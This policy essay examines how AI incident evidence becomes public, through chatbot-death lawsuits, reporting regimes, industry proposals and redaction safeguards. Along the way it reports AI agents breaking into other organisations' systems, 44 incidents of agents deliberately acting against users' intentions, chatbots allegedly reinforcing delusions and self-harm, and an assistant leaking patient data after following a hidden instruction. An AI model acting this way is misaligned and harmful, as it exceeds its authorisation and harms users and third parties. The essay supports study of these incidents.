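Lawsuits over individual deaths have made more chatbot conversations public than any regulator has. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI in August. Their lawyers quoted the conversations at length and alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a session.

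OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the family had quoted selectively. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and it filed the full transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. Both sides' numbers could be right. A safety engineer would need to know how they fit together, such as whether ChatGPT urged him less often as the months passed or whether he learned to get around its urging. Only the judge and the parties can check this, because the transcripts are sealed from the public.

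People still seem to have learned something from the case long before any judge had made a ruling. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which gave other developers a reason to test their models over hundreds of messages instead of a few. OpenAI also introduced parental controls about a month later, though it may have been planning them already.

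The Raines could choose their excerpts because they had the phone, but the family of Suzanne Adams did not have that advantage. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. The estate's lawyers relied on videos he had posted online of his conversations, and said that OpenAI had refused to give them the complete history.

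A dead user's privacy deserves some weight, since people confide in chatbots about their relatives as well as themselves. But in this case the family blamed the company that held the records, so the company had an obvious interest in keeping them private. A neutral person, such as a judge or coroner, could read the whole history and decide which parts the family should see. At present, what a family learns depends on whether someone knows the user's password or the user happened to post the conversations.

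State governments, which have more resources than families, have also sued OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general filed suit on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. The states also choose the examples that make their case look strongest. But a claim that a company misled the public depends on what the company knew, so these suits could reveal internal tests and warnings as well as conversations.

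### Litigation as a source of safety learning

Parties to a lawsuit can obtain evidence that no AI incident-reporting law requires a company to hand over. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, lawyers could request the reviewers' messages about the banned account and question the reviewers under oath, powers that METR did not have at OpenAI.

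Lawsuits are a slow and erratic way to learn about AI incidents, though. The news organisations took 20 months to get a usable sample of user conversations, and OpenAI released several new models in that time. Lawsuits also normally begin only after someone has suffered harm, so they leave out almost all near misses. Each side looks for facts that help it win, and a company facing dozens of claims has good reason to say as little as possible about its mistakes.

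Many cases also end before anyone tests the evidence in public. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits by several families, including one by the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had died by suicide, and did not disclose the terms. Excerpts already in the court file remain public after a settlement, but protective orders commonly require the lawyers to return or destroy the rest of the evidence. A family may badly need the money and privacy that a settlement provides, but other users might have been safer if engineers elsewhere had seen that evidence.

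Some American states limit this kind of secrecy. Florida bars its courts from issuing orders that conceal a "public hazard", which can include a product that has injured people and is likely to do so again. The law protects trade secrets that are not relevant to the hazard. Florida's law does not apply to the California suits over Tumbler Ridge, Adam Raine or Suzanne Adams.

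## Comparing publication regimes

Lawsuits make AI evidence public only as a by-product of the parties trying to win their case. Lawmakers and companies could instead write rules meant to spread safety lessons, and several groups have proposed some. Which rules work best depends heavily on how often incidents come to light without the developer's help. If that is rare, people probably learn more when reports stay confidential and only the lessons are published, because companies report more. If it is common, people can learn more from full publication, but it also does more damage to privacy and security.

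### A model with invented numbers

A simple formula illustrates the trade-off:

Lessons learned = incidents reported × share with usable detail × share of relevant developers reached

The result is the number of incidents an average developer could learn from. All the numbers in the table are invented. Suppose 100 incidents happen in a year, and companies report 60 of them if the reports stay confidential. If every report goes straight to the public, they report only 30, which is as steep a fall as the one in Denmark's aviation reports after the forced release.

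| Regime | Incidents reported | Usable detail | Developers reached | Lessons learned | Lessons if half of incidents come to light anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 30 | 80% | 90% | 21.6 | 46.8 |
| Confidential reports, public lessons | 60 | 60% | 80% | 28.8 | 38.4 |
| Reports seen only by a regulator | 60 | 90% | 10% | 5.4 | 7.2 |

When incidents are known only through company reports, keeping the reports confidential and publishing the lessons ranks above full publication. The two would tie if companies still reported 40 incidents under full publication, so the ranking depends on how strongly publicity deters companies from reporting.

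The last column assumes that 50 of the 100 incidents come to light without the developer reporting them, perhaps because a victim notices, and that companies report the other 50 at the same rates as before. This gives 65 known incidents under full publication and 80 under each of the other two regimes. Full publication now leads because publicity can deter fewer reports. With these numbers, it takes the lead once about 23% of incidents come to light independently.

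Outsiders detect some AI incidents and miss others. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI knew its models were responsible, but at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. Dangerous advice to a single chatbot user may leave no trace outside the conversation.

Explaining a detected incident also usually requires the developer's logs. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep less documentation. If this reduced usable detail under full publication from 80% to below about 66%, confidential reporting would again do better, even if half of the incidents came to light anyway.

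The regulator does badly in this model only because it warns so few developers. If it privately warned 80% of them, its score in the "lessons learned" column would rise from 5.4 to 43.2, the highest of the three. Reaching that share is realistic for a flaw that affects five large laboratories, but much less so for one that affects thousands of companies, since a warning sent to all of them would soon be public.

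The model gives every lesson equal weight and is based on the assumption that developers act on what they read. The FAA's failure to act on information it had before the Washington collision shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

The harms belong beside these results:

| Regime | Harm to privacy | Harm from misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Exposes everyone in the files, permanently | Gives attackers working methods as soon as defenders get them |
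| Confidential reports, public lessons | Exposes people whom an editor fails to disguise, or everyone if the confidential files leak | Low if the editor removes working methods, though hints may remain |
| Reports seen only by a regulator | Exposes people if the regulator's files leak | Low from the reports themselves, but developers without a warning stay open to attack |

It makes more sense to decide which of these harms are unacceptable, and then choose the regime that yields the most lessons without causing them, than to subtract the harms from the lessons to get a single score. A single score would require deciding how many lessons about approving data transfers justify exposing one patient's diagnosis, and nobody has a good way to decide that. The gains and losses also fall on different people, since Dana would lose her privacy so that patients at other clinics could be safer. And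 an average would hide the rare publication, such as one containing a usable method for making a pathogen, that could do more harm than all the others do good.

### Nine industries and seven design choices

Real reporting systems vary in more ways than this. Wei and Heim compared American systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They describe each system by seven choices:

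- **Goal:** safety learning or accountability.
- **People involved:** who submits reports and who receives them.
- **Type of incident:** safety, security or violations of rights.
- **Stage:** a hazard, a situation that exposes people to it, a near miss or actual harm.
- **Enforcement:** voluntary or mandatory.
- **Reporter's identity:** open, confidential or anonymous.
- **Follow-up:** sharing information, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action.

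These choices tend to go together. Mandatory systems usually send reports of severe harm to a regulator. Agencies without enforcement powers usually run voluntary systems that focus on learning, and reporters may trust these agencies more. The agencies may also want the reports more than a regulator does, because a regulator can fear that a large number of incidents will make it look bad.

A rule that covers only severe harm misses most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, the American state laws collect reports of only the rarest and most damaging incidents, and near misses need a separate reporting channel.

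Mandatory reporting has some measured benefits, however. A study by Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, but this is some of the better evidence that a reporting law can reduce harm. The requirement may have worked by making companies afraid of getting caught rather than by teaching them anything, which is a reason to keep an accountability system even if there is a separate system for learning from incidents.

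Several reporting channels can catch more incidents than one channel can. According to Wei and Heim, the FAA learns of an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. But in cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other, and the resulting data is hard to combine. AI reporting could avoid this problem by letting users, staff and companies report through different channels in a common format.

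Wei and Heim did not compare the costs and benefits of these systems, so their work can't show which regime is best. They also chose industries with well-developed reporting, which may make reporting look more workable than it would be in a new industry.

### Five proposals for AI incidents

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, a draft plan published on 4 August 2026, describes a confidential Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) that would turn members' incidents into public guidance. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, set out CSET's plan for mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, propose a voluntary federal hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards but doesn't enforce laws.

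The other two arrangements are already partly in use. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have had an agreement to share safety information since March 2025. METR published its proposal for independent investigations on 28 July 2026, a day before its staff first visited OpenAI.

| Proposal | Who receives evidence | Who decides on redactions | What the public gets, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
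| SAFE | The exchange, within four business days; affected organisations as soon as possible | Apparently the reporting company, for its own public report | A preliminary report within 30 days, with exceptions; general guidance later |
| CSET's hybrid system | An independent outside body; an investigation agency for major incidents | Left for later work | Safety recommendations, with no set date |
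| Federal hub | NIST or a similar agency | Probably the hub's staff | Less detailed data than the government gets, with no set date |
| Frontier Model Forum | Other member companies | The company that shares | Some general guidance, with no set date |
| METR's investigations | Independent researchers | Depends on the agreement with the company | Narrow findings early; full findings after weeks or months |

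SAFE would cover many more incidents than the state laws. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report some near misses and any case in which an AI system enters another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects a problem. The clinic leak would count, and so would Anthropic's break-ins, because the draft makes no exception for a model that believed it was in a simulation. Members would have to preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials, and give an update on repairs within 90 days.

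The requirement to publish within 30 days is weak because it is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive), and a company's lawyers could nearly always find a legal constraint. SAFE also can't compel anyone to join. OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance behind it when the draft came out, and the draft offers no legal protection that might attract them. The organisers are counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats. More than 120 organisations support the alliance, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, so SAFE could still be useful for companies that run AI agents, even if the largest laboratories don't join.

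CSET's plan is better at finding incidents that companies don't want to report, because citizens could report them too. Dixon and Frase also suggest automatic recorders for AI systems, similar to flight recorders, and an independent agency to investigate major incidents. A recorder would give investigators usable detail even if the developer wrote a poor report, but somebody has to decide who may read the recording. Dixon and Frase acknowledge that companies will worry about proprietary data and security. They leave the rules for sharing data to a later paper, so their plan covers who should report much more fully than what to publish.

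The federal hub would give companies a good reason to share incident reports without offering them immunity. Only contributors that let the hub share redacted, anonymous versions of their reports would get earlier or fuller access to other contributors' reports. However, a company with few incidents of its own could gain a lot while sharing very little. The promise of confidentiality is also weak. Only government agencies would see sensitive details about AI systems, but those agencies could include the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court. Croxton and colleagues want steps to minimise retribution, but a cautious company lawyer would want a firmer guarantee.

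The Frontier Model Forum works most like the private warnings in the model. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about flaws in models, threats from attackers, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, which recipients may use only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies but doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't judge how large they are. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions plans to include other frontier developers and to share tools too sensitive to publish.

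The Forum also argues that sharing information should not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. That is probably true for early warnings and minor flaws. But it would be bad if companies told five competitors about a serious incident instead of telling the authorities.

The summer of 2026 showed the limits of sharing incident information only among members of a private group. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum, yet it was OpenAI's public announcement that prompted Anthropic's search. OpenAI had known what had happened for only a day or two by then, so the Forum had little time to act first. But the Forum's agreement did not include AISI or Hugging Face.

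METR's proposal would produce the most detailed evidence. As The Decoder describes it, companies would keep a record of incidents and submit the worst ones to an investigation that independent researchers lead or at least review in depth. The investigators would establish what the agents did and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, then look for the cause in training. This would require rerunning the models, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough version, someone would retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

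METR's actual terms at OpenAI fell well short of this. In September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to ask OpenAI whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and can bring in experts such as METR. Such a body would fix the main weakness of METR's proposal, that a company can refuse.

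Wider access also creates another place where secrets can leak. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what. Even so, METR reported two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and attackers later probed METR's own systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Any regulator or exchange that collects incident files from many companies would be an even more attractive target.

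### Are AI laboratories like pilots?

SAFE and the federal hub are both modeled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the adviser and pilot Gabriel Accascina supports the comparison from experience. Accascina once entered controlled airspace by mistake after another radio call blocked part of an instruction, and reported it to NASA. But SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, which is a public body with no commercial interest in the reports. SAFE's members would be mostly companies, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

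A trusted recipient may not be enough, either. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and that some later left because they thought it was ineffective. An industry can therefore largely ignore a system that worked well elsewhere, although the number of companies doesn't show how many rail workers the system covered.

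The bigger difference is that pilots and companies face different incentives. A pilot who makes a mistake may lose a licence and a career, and is often in as much danger as the passengers. An AI laboratory decides how quickly to release a product, earns money from it, and can treat a fine as a business expense. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina's article, doubts that lawmakers or voters would offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get, especially after the incidents of 2026. Flores also points out that air traffic controllers can see on radar when an aircraft is in the wrong place, even if nobody reports it, while an AI overseer that relies on voluntary reports has no equivalent way to detect incidents.

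Immunity would also take more from victims than it does in aviation, where pilots get none after an accident. If the law gave the clinic's developer immunity from every claim over the leak, the 212 patients would lose their right to compensation in exchange for a report that might help somebody else.

Wei and Heim add other reasons for doubt. Competition may discourage AI developers from sharing technical details. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's voluntary programmes, but they barely exist in the AI industry. The FAA also works closely with airlines, and a regulator that worked as closely with AI companies could become too friendly to them.

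Large laboratories may not need legal immunity to share information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a May 2026 report. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against users' intentions. No law protected the companies from the consequences of what METR might find. But they chose to take part, and they might be less open with a stranger or a regulator.

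The case for protection is much stronger for individual employees. An engineer who approved a risky test is much like a pilot who misheard an instruction. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Croxton and colleagues propose forbidding employers from retaliating against staff who report to the hub.

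Small companies fall in between. A four-person firm that built the clinic's assistant could go bankrupt after one public report, and it has no legal department to advise it on what it must disclose. Regulators could reduce the firm's fine if it promptly and honestly reported an unintentional fault. The law could also protect the firm's internal analysis from use in court, as it does hospitals' patient safety reports, though patients could still sue. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has a much weaker claim to this leniency.

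### Safeguards against excessive secrecy

Under any regime except full publication, someone decides what to withhold and can make mistakes or abuse that power. Accascina suggests a default of confidential reports and public lessons, with exceptions that are "narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited". The company could correct errors and point out risks, but would not be the only judge of whether publication is safe. Four safeguards could put this into practice.

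Requiring a reason for each redaction is the least burdensome option, and California already does this for published safety frameworks. But a company can label any embarrassing information a trade secret, so the reason should also name the harm that publication would cause. EU courts expected the drug company PTC to explain the harm in this way.

**An independent reviewer** can catch a false reason for a redaction because the reviewer reads the redacted text. METR (2025) saw the redacted and unredacted versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions justified on balance. Reviewers are slower and more expensive, and they have less freedom to object if the company can stop inviting them. A regulator could reduce this dependence on the company by choosing the reviewer and charging the company for the review.

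**An expiry date** suits information that needs to stay secret only for a time. The location of a flaw is dangerous until users install the patch, and a training method may be worth little to competitors after two years. When the date arrives, the company has to publish the information or justify keeping it secret for longer. Personal data and instructions for making a pathogen should have no automatic expiry, because they can remain harmful indefinitely.

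In **a public statement on withheld evidence**, investigators disclose whether their conclusions depend on material that readers can't see. METR's investigators included one in their report on OpenAI. Such a statement is most useful when a report has many redactions. It covers only the questions the investigators were allowed to ask, so it should also list any important questions outside their remit.

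The reviewer is probably the most important of the four safeguards, since a company can undermine the other three by giving misleading reasons, choosing distant expiry dates and writing a reassuring statement about itself. The table shows how the safeguards apply to the clinic's transcript.

| Item | Developer's reason for withholding it | Reviewer's decision | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's name and medication | Privacy | Withhold | None |
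| Formula for ranking slots | Trade secret | Withhold | Two years |
| Wording of the hidden instruction | Would help attackers | Send to affected developers; withhold from the public | 90 days after those developers receive it |
| Server name and access key | Clinic's security | Withhold | None, since readers learn nothing from them |
| Chain of thought | Trade secret | Publish without Dana's details, because four sentences would not help a competitor | Not needed |
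| Unopened alert | Harm to reputation | Publish | Not needed |

The reviewer could confirm in the public statement that the explanation of the leak doesn't depend on anything still hidden. The reviewer would also have to admit that outside researchers can't yet test whether other assistants would follow the same instruction, and give the date when they can.
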